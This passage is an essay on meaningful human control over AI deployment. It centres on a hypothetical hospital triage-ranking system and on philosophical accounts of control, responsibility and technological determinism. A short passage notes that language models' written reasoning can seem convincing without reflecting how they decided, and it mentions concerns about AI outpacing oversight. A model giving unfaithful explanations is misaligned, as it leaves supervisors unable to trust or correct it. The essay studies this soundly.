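# What meaningful human control over AI deployment requires

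## Deployment decisions and the people who make them

Deployment means putting an AI system to use for a particular task, in a particular place, on particular people. For example, a bank deploys AI when it uses software to screen loan applications, as does a school when it uses a program to mark essays. The organisation that puts the system to use is the deployer, and the company that provides it is the supplier. Control over deployment is the power to decide whether and where an organisation uses an AI system, and to reverse that decision. It differs from control in operation, which is the power to supervise, correct or stop a system already in use.

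People can have a good deal of control over how an AI system operates without having any over whether it is deployed. A teacher may be free to correct every mark an essay-grading program gives but have had no say in buying it. Laws and official statements about keeping humans in control of AI deal mostly with the teacher's power to correct. They deal less with who bought the program, who could have stopped the purchase, and whether anyone can still undo it.

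### Building, deploying and supervising

Different people usually decide to build an AI system, decide to deploy it for a given task, and supervise it once it runs. A decision to build a system does not settle whether to deploy it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) follows two public-service projects, one that screens people by their body measurements and one that looks for signs of risk in speech. In one of them, the team had a model ready but deliberately held back a faster rollout because the training data still covered too narrow a range of the population it was meant for. In both projects, the main question was less whether the model worked than whether the institution could collect the right data, send the results to qualified people and sustain the work over time. Two cases cannot show how often teams hold back a model that is ready.

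*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three usual arrangements for supervising an AI system, all of which assume that the system is already in place. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. Someone over the loop might conclude from a bad year's figures that the system should be removed, but that helps only if the job includes the authority to remove it.

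Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, using their vital signs, the triage nurse's notes and any past records. The nurse can move a patient up or down the list but has to type in a reason. The supplier decided to build the system, the hospital's managers decided to deploy it, and the nurse supervises it. The nurse can correct a poor ranking on a given night, but can only complain if the whole idea of ranking patients this way is poor.

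### Who could have said no

At least five parties had some chance to refuse the ranking system, at different moments and at very different prices.

| Who | What they could refuse | When | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | To allow or fund AI ranking of emergency patients | Before any sale; later, by a ban or recall | Every hospital forgoes the benefit, if there is one |
| Supplier | To build the system, or to sell it for emergency use | Before release, and at each sale | Revenue, perhaps to a rival who sells anyway |
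| Hospital | To sign the contract, or to renew it | Before purchase; later, after staff have reorganised around the system | Little at first, then retraining and disruption |
| Clinician | To back the purchase, if anyone asks; to follow a particular ranking | During procurement; then on every shift | Friction with managers; time, and blame if the override goes wrong |
| Patient | To let a machine rank them | On arrival, if anyone tells them | Possibly slower care, or a journey to another hospital |

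For people near the bottom of the table, refusal comes later and tends to hurt more. A bad ranking also harms them first.

A government's refusal is the most powerful of the five because it can rule out a use for everybody. In practice, though, governments often don't decide whether a given emergency department should use a system. *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes a gap between the authorisation of a product and the readiness of a particular clinic to use it. In many health systems, local procurement shapes adoption, and individual organisations make the key decisions about validation, safety and oversight. A regulator's approval allows the hospital to buy the ranking system, but the hospital decides whether it should.

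A supplier that can leave the hospital to answer for the system has little reason to refuse the sale. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks.

The remaining decision-maker is the hospital, which is itself made up of a number of people. In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked leaders of American medical research institutions how they decide on generative AI, software that produces content such as text and images. Thirty-six answered in full. Senior leaders took part in the decisions at 94.4% of the institutions, and 61.1% of respondents described a centralised, top-down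 process, though committees drawn from several departments, rather than a single executive, led the process at 80.6% of the institutions. Nurses, patients and community representatives took part significantly less often than senior leaders. Where an institution had no formal AI committee, patients and community representatives took no part. The sample is small, the leaders were describing their own institutions, and most of these were still experimenting, so the figures apply only roughly to a system that ranks patients.

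Doctors seem to have more say in deployment decisions than nurses. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reports interviews from a European hospital network in which participants described physicians as central to development, testing, procurement and use, alongside IT, legal, finance and management staff. But the physicians' roles varied a good deal. Some senior clinicians helped judge whether a tool was worth its price, while others only used the tools they were given.

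Sometimes there is no deployment decision to take part in. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their electronic health records in 2024. If the ranking system comes as a new function in record software the hospital already runs, there may be no separate purchase to vote down. Clinicians also bring in tools themselves. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey of doctors who care for hospital inpatients, documents widespread adoption without institutional oversight. Control over deployment then moves from the hospital to the doctor, and the patient is no better off.

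Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. One group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. So the claim "humans control the ranking system" is incomplete without saying which humans, and whether they control the next ranking or the contract.

The difference also affects who takes the blame. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes four things that people often confuse: legal liability, the clinician's duty to review what the system produces, the hospital's duties in procurement and monitoring, and the supplier's duties on accuracy and updates. The studies it covers leave all four under-specified. A nurse who diligently reviews the system's output every night for a year can't make up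 for a hospital's careless purchase, but may still be blamed for harm to a patient because the nurse was closest when it happened.

How much say patients want over AI is not entirely clear. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know that an AI system is affecting them, so they cannot refuse it. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, a national survey, 104 of 146 respondents (71%) wanted to be asked for permission before AI interpreted their child's scans. But people who want to be asked about their own child do not necessarily want to decide what a hospital buys. The patients in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* thought that the health system or their own clinician should determine whether an algorithm was safe. When asked about taking part in oversight, they were interested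 but unsure.

The ranking system also shows a limit to individual permission. If parents object to the use of AI on their child's scan, a radiologist can read it unaided without affecting other patients. But a patient who declines the ranking still needs a place in the queue, and where the nurse puts that patient affects how long others wait. Opting out can spare one person a machine assessment, but it doesn't settle whether the emergency department should use machine rankings at all. If patients are to have a say in that decision, they need to have it as a group, before the hospital buys the system.

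### What public statements mean by control

Official promises of human control rarely cover the decision to deploy. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on public-sector algorithms, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. Many of the policies treat such oversight as what makes an algorithm acceptable. Washington State, for instance, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain circumstances if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

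Green objects that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the overseeing these policies expect of them. Green also objects that, by assuming people can, the policies provide "a false sense of security in adopting algorithms" and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the staff who operate them. Even a person who catches every error, Green adds, cannot fix a system that is unjust when it works correctly. Better supervision also makes it harder to argue that an agency should not have adopted the system at all. Green therefore proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before they use it. The policies in the survey seldom provide for refusing to deploy a system, but the survey is some years old, and even then Green recorded exceptions, including American cities that had banned police use of facial recognition.

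Writing on advanced AI has a similar slant. Chin and colleagues observe that "loss of control" in this literature usually means losing control of the AI, rather than of the things people care about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places loss of control among the risks from malfunctions and treats risks to human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk. This is a sensible way to sort technical dangers, but a hospital whose ranking system works exactly as designed has had no loss of control in this sense, no matter how few people agreed to the system.

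On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' select committees. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. It was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

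Burnham responded by proposing a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain leads in 2027. The compact is intended for signing at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The article also reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so American support is doubtful. Burnham accepted that action could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

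The Prime Minister's Office published the proposal's four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and each looks different from the perspective of the emergency department.

The principle on control concerns how a system is used once it is in operation. Burnham told the committee that there had to be "control at every level", but explained this as AI doing what we want, and our being able to tell when it goes wrong and intervene. The nurse who spots a bad ranking and overrides it has satisfied this principle. "What we want" could be stretched to include whether we want the system in the first place, though nothing else in the statement supports that reading.

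Transparency, in Burnham's sense, requires developers to be open with governments and the public about risks and to report incidents quickly. This would help a hospital decide whether to buy a product, but it would not require the hospital to tell patients in the waiting room that software had set the order in which they would be seen. Independent verification is also limited, because outside experts would check whether developers are managing the risks, which helps establish how safe a product is but not where it should be used.

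The remaining principle comes closest to addressing where AI is used. The written version calls for AI that is a force for good, "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors". The prime minister called this an "AI for good" principle and spoke of concentrating models in the hands of good actors, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) posted as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The principle does separate some uses and users from others, but the hospital easily satisfies it because it is a good actor with a medical purpose. The principle therefore gives a reluctant nurse or patient no ground for objecting and, if anything, counts in favour of the purchase.

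Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This claim addresses who decides, and it goes further towards control over deployment than any of the four principles. But it applies only to the state, and a government could honour it in full while every hospital bought its systems in private. None of this is a criticism of the compact as a response to self-improving AI, which is the danger Burnham had in mind. But the statement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" does not settle any question about the emergency department.

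Two parliamentary committees approach control over AI deployment differently. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls for independent checks on safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop, partly so that Britain can "diffuse AI throughout our economy and society". Its goal is wide deployment, which depends on the trust that safety earns. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also values growth, but it would ban the most dangerous uses outright. Parliament would then be controlling deployment on everyone's behalf.

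### Three questions, and the places where they are hardest

The hospital's purchase raises three questions about control, one of which is what control consists of. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control require, roughly, that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its results be traceable to someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. An off switch alone does not meet this standard. It is debatable whether the standard covers the decision to deploy or only what happens afterwards.

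Another question is whether people choose freely when they are under pressure to adopt AI. Suppose the hospital buys the ranking system because neighbouring hospitals have one and its insurer has begun to ask why it does not. Nobody forced the managers to sign, but it is still fair to ask how free they were. The answer matters for anyone who defends the spread of AI on the ground that people chose it.

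The last question is whether people can still choose to stop using the technology once they depend on it. After ten years, the nurses who could triage a crowded waiting room without the system may have retired, and the department may have fewer staff because the system saved time. The managers would still have the right to cancel the contract, but doing so could put patients at risk.

All this is hardest in schools and clinics. An adult who dislikes a shopping assistant can close it and shop elsewhere. A child generally can't leave school legally, and a person with chest pain can't safely look for another clinic because they need care within minutes. Pupils and patients also depend on professionals whose judgment they cannot easily check, which makes it awkward to question the tools those professionals use. A patient who would rather not have an AI scribe (software that records a consultation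 and drafts the notes) has to tell the doctor whose goodwill they need. The doctor or teacher may not have chosen the tool either. A school district or hospital board often chose it months earlier, in a meeting that neither the patient nor the pupil's parents knew about.

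## What counts as control, and what makes it meaningful

Whether a hospital controls the ranking system it bought depends on how control is defined. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a "foregone conclusion". Someone who wants the sun to rise doesn't control it, since it would rise anyway. Winning a lottery isn't control either, because luck isn't reliable. The definition suits the question of deployment because it treats choosing a goal as part of control, whereas engineers usually start with a goal somebody has already chosen, such as the temperature of a room.

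The rule about foregone conclusions excludes deployments that an organization did nothing to bring about. If a hospital gets the ranking system in a software update, for example, its managers did not exercise control in getting it by this definition, even if they are pleased to have it.

### Four things a hospital would need

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control must have. Their examples are mostly thermostats and delivery companies, but all four apply to deciding whether to deploy a system as well as to running it.

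One part of control is the ability to set and revise goals. Goals form a hierarchy in which lower ones serve higher ones. A hospital wants to treat the sickest patients first, so it wants to assess people faster, so it installs a ranking system. To stay in control, it must be able to drop a lower goal that stops serving the higher one. In practice, someone must be able to put the question of whether to keep the system on an agenda, and get the system removed if the answer is no. A five-year contract with no break clause removes that ability for the full term, however well the nurses supervise the system.

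Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The nurse at the desk is part of a fast loop: she sees a ranking, judges it and moves the patient. The loop for deployment is slower and involves other people. Someone has to measure whether patients do better than they did without the system, and a board has to consider the result and be able to suspend or remove the system. A hospital can have plenty of data about the fast loop but hardly any about the slow one. For instance, a count of how often nurses override the rankings doesn't show whether the department would be better off without the system. The loop also has to run often enough. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that took one reading a year could not keep a room warm. A yearly review is likewise too infrequent for software that the supplier changes every month.

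The third requirement is enough capacity to meet disturbances, which the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that copes with a mild winter but not a blizzard lacks it. For a deployment decision, the disturbances might be a steep price rise, a run of bad rankings or the supplier's bankruptcy. The hospital's capacity to respond consists of nurses who can triage unaided, a paper protocol, a second supplier and some money. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If a hospital still has the nurses but its managers would never let the department run without the software, the capacity is of no use.

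Finally, the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole, at least where the two overlap. A hospital, for example, should care if its purchasing office is judged on savings, its IT department wants one system on every site, and its supplier earns a fee for each patient ranked. Each could do its job well, and together they could keep in place a system that the clinicians think is harming patients. However, enforcing alignment usually narrows what each part can do. If every department could switch the system off, the hospital would have more ways to respond to problems at night but less consistency between departments.

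Chin and colleagues also write their definition of control as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is the means of reaching it. The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the means can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of a goal g if they have some s available for which f(g, s) = yes. Suppose g is "rank tonight's patients by urgency" and a second goal, h, is "run the department safely without the software". The hospital may have the means for g but not for h. It is then in control of the ranking but not of the deployment, even though the staff and contract are the same in both cases.

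One problem with the definition is that people can apparently gain control by wanting less. A hospital with no means of achieving h could give up h and then be able to achieve all its remaining goals. Chin and colleagues' example of resetting a goal is a job applicant who, after repeated failures, claims unemployment benefits or retires early. This could be a sensible change of plan or a defeat, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two. Chin and colleagues partly answer this problem by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in one domain as a partial loss of control. By that standard, managers who could no longer even consider working without the software would have lost some control, however content they were.

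The definition also leaves open whether the goals are good and who is responsible for the results. A hospital that aimed to turn away its poorest patients, and reliably did so, would be in control. The word "meaningful" is meant to add responsibility to control, but not necessarily good goals.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Many people feared that if such a weapon killed civilians, nobody could fairly be held responsible. Involving a person would not be enough if that person only pressed a button when a light came on. The phrase attracted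 wide support, perhaps partly because it was vague. Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally agreed definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential account of what meaningful human control is. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998 to explain how people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has causes. According to this theory, responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts.

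The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that if there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that somebody in the street needs help and know that he ought to go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors. We excuse him because his behaviour does not respond to the reason.

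The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by believing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who has been brainwashed may reason well and still fail this test. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because they have made that process their own.

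Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They adapt both parts of guidance control to cover such machines, and present the resulting conditions as necessary for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". It must be possible to demonstrate and verify this, however many layers of software lie between a person and the effects. The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which, roughly, a belief tracks a fact if the belief would have been different had the fact been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and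 it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A hospital's system for ranking patients would have the same defect if it did well by relying on who arrived by ambulance, because it would rank a very sick patient who came by taxi too low.

A system has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the hospital concluded that severe pain should count for more, the rankings should change.

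The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know exactly where the ranking system is weak but regard its use as the hospital's business, while the medical director accepts responsibility but overestimates the system. Neither the engineers nor the director would satisfy the condition, even though together they have the required knowledge and sense of responsibility.

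Systems that meet both conditions can still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes how the idea has since spread from weapons to driving and medicine. Robotic surgery has raised few difficulties so far because the robot usually copies the surgeon's hand movements. Cars have been harder. Researchers on automated driving now arrange reasons on a scale from near to distant, with a driver's intention to turn at one end and society's norms at the other. Calvert criticises one of the main military frameworks for focusing almost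 entirely on the operator, when regulators, designers and the wider society also exercise control from a distance. This correction is useful for thinking about deployment, since nearly everyone who could have refused the hospital's ranking system works far from the triage desk. Calvert also accepts the common complaint that the idea is too abstract for engineers to build from.

### A hospital that had to buy

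Suppose the ranking system meets both conditions. It responds to the patients' symptoms and to the hospital's policy on urgency. The medical director understands it thoroughly and accepts that patients may hold her responsible for it. But the managers would rather not have bought it, and did so because the region's only insurer requires it and the hospital cannot open without insurance. Is the system under meaningful human control?

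Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system need not always track the reasons of its operator or deployer, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people along the chain, such as designers, legislators and policy-makers. Read literally, this means the insurer's reasons might be enough.

Guidance control also does not depend on having alternatives. For Fischer and Ravizza, it depends on how the actual process of decision is disposed to respond to reasons, and a person can have that disposition without being able to bring about a different outcome. For example, a learner driver turns left because left is the way home. Her instructor has a second steering wheel and would have forced a left turn if she had tried to go right. She still guided the car, because the instructor never had to touch the wheel. The medical director could likewise run the system well and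 for good reasons, even if not having it was never an option.

Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that excuse people, so if the insurer's demand is a threat, the managers arguably lacked guidance control over signing the contract. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to what the system does, rather than to the signing. A hospital can also run out of options without anyone threatening it, for instance because every other product has left the market.

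The theory can also trace responsibility back beyond the hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all the prisoners will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a pilot whose cockpit system will not let him avoid a collision. If he could have checked the system beforehand and didn't, he may be responsible. If he was not at fault, responsibility may pass to the people who designed or inspected it. By the same reasoning, the insurer is partly responsible for what the ranking system does.

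That seems right as a judgment about blame, but it doesn't solve the hospital's problem, because agreeing that a shooting isn't Jim's fault doesn't make him any more able to prevent it.

The theory does address deployment. In the weapons debate, one proposal was that commanders could keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they launched an autonomous weapon, with nobody supervising the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised well in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general would also have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, whether staff could switch it off at once and how well the operators were trained. This is a demanding standard for a decision to deploy, but the theory takes for granted that whoever decides is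 able to refuse, as a general could leave the weapon behind if the answers were bad. That assumption is natural in an army but false in the insured hospital.

If meaningful human control is to include control over deployment, it needs a further condition, which could be modelled on the tracking condition. Tracking requires that a system's behaviour would change if the relevant reasons changed. The further condition would apply the same test to the system's presence. The hospital would have done without the system if the case against using it there had been strong enough, and would remove it if the case became strong enough later. A hospital that can decline the system, and can later withdraw at a cost it can bear, may well meet this condition. The insured hospital does not, because even a damning trial of the system would not have released the hospital from its contract.

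However, the insurer might also have read the trial and dropped its demand. The system's presence would then respond to reasons, but only through the insurer. Patients might be just as safe, but neither the hospital nor anyone accountable to the patients would have control over the deployment. So the condition also has to specify who can act on the reasons. It is reasonable to require that they include at least the deployer or some body accountable to the people on whom the system is used.

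One might object that this asks too much, since hospitals also have no practical alternative to electricity and nobody thinks their wiring is out of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could add that they set out to explain responsibility, and that people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided. Both points have some force. They are reasons to treat the further condition as a matter of degree and keep it separate from tracking and tracing, instead of declaring every unavoidable system uncontrolled. Separating them also helps because a badly supervised system needs a different remedy from a well-supervised one that nobody could refuse. But responsibility is not the only reason to want control, since a hospital that can't refuse a bad system can't protect its patients from it, whoever is to blame.

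### Which reasons, and what happens when they run out

The tracking condition depends on what counts as a reason, and the term is ambiguous. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that move someone to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. In the emergency department, a nurse might want to move a patient up the list because he is shouting, when she has a normative reason to move up the quiet patient whose face is drooping.

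Much of the work on meaningful human control treats reasons as intentions or plans, which makes them close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, using the example of a drug addict. The addict has a motivating reason for every dose, because she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. But she can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would be in control of her drug use. A ranking system should therefore track what actually matters to the patients' care, even when the staff overlook it.

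Kozlovski (2025) thinks, in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, that this goes too far in some cases. In one example, a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The normative reasons are all against the trip, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. The example matters for deployment because people sometimes have a claim to make bad decisions. A patient may have a poor reason for not wanting software to rank her, but her wish may still deserve some weight.

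Veluwenkamp raises a second problem, about whose reasons a system tracks. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a normative reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If a patient's suffering counts in favour of treating him quickly, it does so for the nurse, the software designer and the insurer alike. The nurse then has no separate set of reasons, so we cannot work out who is responsible for the system from the reasons it tracks.

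Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the theory three possible responses. They can deny that moral reasons are shared in this way, which would mean rejecting many widely held theories. They can return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for doing so. Or they can stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and use the tracing condition instead. Veluwenkamp prefers this third option, which is probably the least damaging to the theory, but it makes the case of the insured hospital more awkward. The person who most clearly satisfies the tracing condition is the medical director, who understands the system, accepts her role and had no say in the purchase. Unless we also trace responsibility back to the insurer, the theory identifies the wrong person, or at least only one of the right ones.

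Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often do not settle what to do. They may rule out some options and leave several others, none of which is best, though they are not equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law ought to decide the matter, but it usually wouldn't.

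Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, when the reasons would have supported either. The doctor has to explain the choice, and it isn't enough to say that A is younger, because other facts favour B. Kozlovski argues that the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in to break such deadlocks. Some theorists want systems to make no recommendation in these cases, but if the cases are common, the systems will not be much use. Kozlovski leaves other possible remedies for future research. One is to adopt a more precise standard, somewhat arbitrarily. Another comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that people can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason to prefer it.

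When a hospital buys the ranking system, it may be adopting the supplier's choice about a trade-off that reasons alone could not settle, such as how to weigh severe pain against a small risk of death.

The decision to deploy may itself be of this kind. Faster and more consistent triage is good, and so is a nurse who makes up her own mind about each patient, and there may be no common measure for the two. If several answers are acceptable, it matters a good deal who chooses, whereas if there were always a best answer, it might not matter much whether the insurer or the hospital found it. Kozlovski does not draw this conclusion, but it gives people a reason to want control over deployment even where those who would otherwise decide are competent and well-meaning. This reason does not apply to every decision, because a ranking system that often misses heart attacks is simply a bad one, and nobody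 needs to make a personal commitment to reject it.

### Whether more control is always better

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that more control isn't always better. As Chin and colleagues summarise him, control has several dimensions (it can be direct or indirect, for instance, and robust or fragile), and its value depends on what is being controlled. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people often isn't, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm is mainly concerned with robots that look and behave like people. If wanting complete control over a person is wrong, he argues, there may be something distasteful about wanting complete control over a lifelike imitation of one. But losing control over such a robot could be dangerous, so he generally advises against building them without a very good reason.

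One reply is that limited but considerable control is enough for safety, and that we accept such control even over people. Employers have some control over their staff, for example, and teachers have some over their pupils.

The distinction between controlling oneself and controlling others applies to AI deployment, although the worry about robots does not apply to a ranking system, which doesn't look like a person. When a hospital board gains the power to decide which systems its nurses use, the nurses gain no control and may well lose some. A government that bans AI rankings takes a choice away from hospitals that wanted them. Patients who win a veto over the system also gain power over other patients. Anyone proposing to increase control over deployment should therefore say who would gain power and over whom.

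More control can also be worse for the person who has it. A passenger who can make a self-driving car stop abruptly on a motorway has more control than one who can only ask it to pull over, but is less safe.

### What a signature shows

Many organisations try to secure human control by having a person approve the machine's recommendations. Green warned that even a conscientious person might fail at this, and the philosophical literature helps explain why.

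Kozlovski discusses a case devised by Baum and colleagues (2022). Herbert, a personnel executive, has the final say over whom his company hires. The company gives him software that recommends which applicants to reject. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. He follows its recommendation and rejects an applicant called April. He has real authority, since nobody would have stopped him from hiring her. But he doesn't know that he is discriminating, so it seems unfair to blame him. He also can't explain why the software recommended rejecting her, and the rejection doesn't express his values. So no one at the company can properly answer for the rejection, even though a person signs off on every decision.

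The example is invented, so it shows how approval can fail but not how often. Herbert lacked information rather than power. In Chin and colleagues' terms, he could decide and intervene, but he could not sense what mattered.

Kozlovski gives several reasons for caution about the obvious remedy of making the software explain itself. A recommendation may depend on thousands of variables that each contribute a little, so any short explanation misleads. Some methods use a second model to interpret the first, and its explanation may be plausible but false. Language models can write out their reasoning, but Barez and colleagues (2025), whom Kozlovski quotes, warn that this text can seem convincing without faithfully reflecting how the model reached its decision. A fluent but false explanation may be worse for a supervisor than none, because it gives her a reason to stop looking. And where the reasons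 really do support several options, she may see nothing to object to and go along with the machine.

Even a well-informed supervisor can make a system less accurate. Suppose the hospital's system ranks 1,000 patients and gets 20 of them wrong. The nurse corrects 10 of those errors but also mistakenly changes 2% of the 980 correct rankings, or about 20. The department ends up with roughly 30 wrong rankings instead of 20. Judging by those totals, she should trust the system, but then all 20 of the original errors would get through. The figures are made up and treat all errors as equal, whereas a nurse who catches a heart attack is well worth having even if she misplaces a few sprained ankles. Still, the example shows why a hospital can't assume that adding a human check makes its system safer. It has to count both the errors that the checks correct and the errors they introduce.

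The problem tends to get worse as the system gets better. If it made only 2 errors in 1,000 rankings, the nurse would have little practice at recognising them, on top of any skill she lost by relying on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for their decisions can also come to feel less responsible for the consequences. The nurse also has an incentive to agree with the system on a busy night, because she has to give a reason only when she overrides a ranking.

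Human approval can still work where the supervisor has independent information, enough time, and a real chance of being right when the machine is wrong, and faces no penalty for saying so. Without these conditions, her control is nominal, because she has the authority to change the outcome but hardly ever has grounds to use it.

A hospital committee approving the purchase of an AI system can be in much the same position as Herbert if it has only the supplier's own accuracy figures, an hour to discuss them and a launch date that the chief executive has already announced. It could do better by adapting the questions that the general was supposed to answer: how the system performs on patients like theirs, whether staff can switch it off at once, who could tamper with it and how well the nurses have been trained to use it. The committee should also decide in advance which answers would lead it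 to refuse, because if none would, it has no control over the deployment.

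## Whether societies choose their technologies

A hospital committee has little reason to examine an AI system closely if its members believe that every hospital will end up with one anyway. That belief is a form of technological determinism. Van de Poel's *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* explains that determinists usually claim both that technology develops according to its own laws, with hardly any room for human choice, and that its effects on society are fixed. The committee's decision comes between these two stages, after a technology has been developed and before it affects society. Someone could believe that software for ranking patients was bound to be invented and still think that hospitals are free not to use it.

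### Ellul and Heidegger

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul presented one of the bleakest forms of determinism in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines. Ellul argued that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they no longer really choose, because they adopt whichever one does. He also argued that each new technique creates problems and opportunities that lead to further techniques, so the whole system grows without anyone planning it. And because techniques depend on one another, he thought people could rarely change one without disturbing many others.

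In the emergency department, the managers would compare waiting times with and without the ranking system and buy it if it shortened them. The system would then produce data that made bed-planning software worth having, and using both would make paper notes impractical. People would have made decisions throughout, but other managers would have made the same ones.

The weak point in Ellul's argument is that a method is efficient only relative to a goal. The ranking system might shorten the average wait but miss more heart attacks, and managers cannot decide how to weigh one against the other by measuring speed alone. Ellul could reply that managers tend to favour whatever goal is easiest to measure. They often do, but this is not inevitable, because a committee can notice the habit and correct it.

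In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger sees the wish for control itself as the problem. He accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks this description misses what is distinctive about modern technology. An old windmill turns when the wind blows, whereas a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine makes the river a supplier of water power, available on demand. Tourism also treats the Rhine as something on call, for tour groups to inspect. For Heidegger, modern technology is this way of seeing everything as stock to be held ready for use, and its chief characteristics are "regulating and securing".

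If so, the demand to master technology comes from the same outlook. People who think of technology as a tool want to control it, and want this more urgently as they seem to lose control. But this treats technology as one more thing to regulate and secure. On this view, a hospital that answers complaints about its ranking system with a dashboard, an override target and a quarterly review has added to what people were complaining about.

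This view is not quite fatalism, because *The Question Concerning Technology* also describes the way the world shows itself to people in a given age as "never a fate that compels", and holds that people become free by attending to it. That is of limited use to a committee comparing two products, since good and bad ranking systems both treat patients as items in a queue, as does a nurse with a clipboard. Heidegger's point does apply to a committee that decides every purchase itself but only ever asks which product handles the most patients per hour. Such a committee would control deployment only in a rather weak sense.

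### Winner's two opponents

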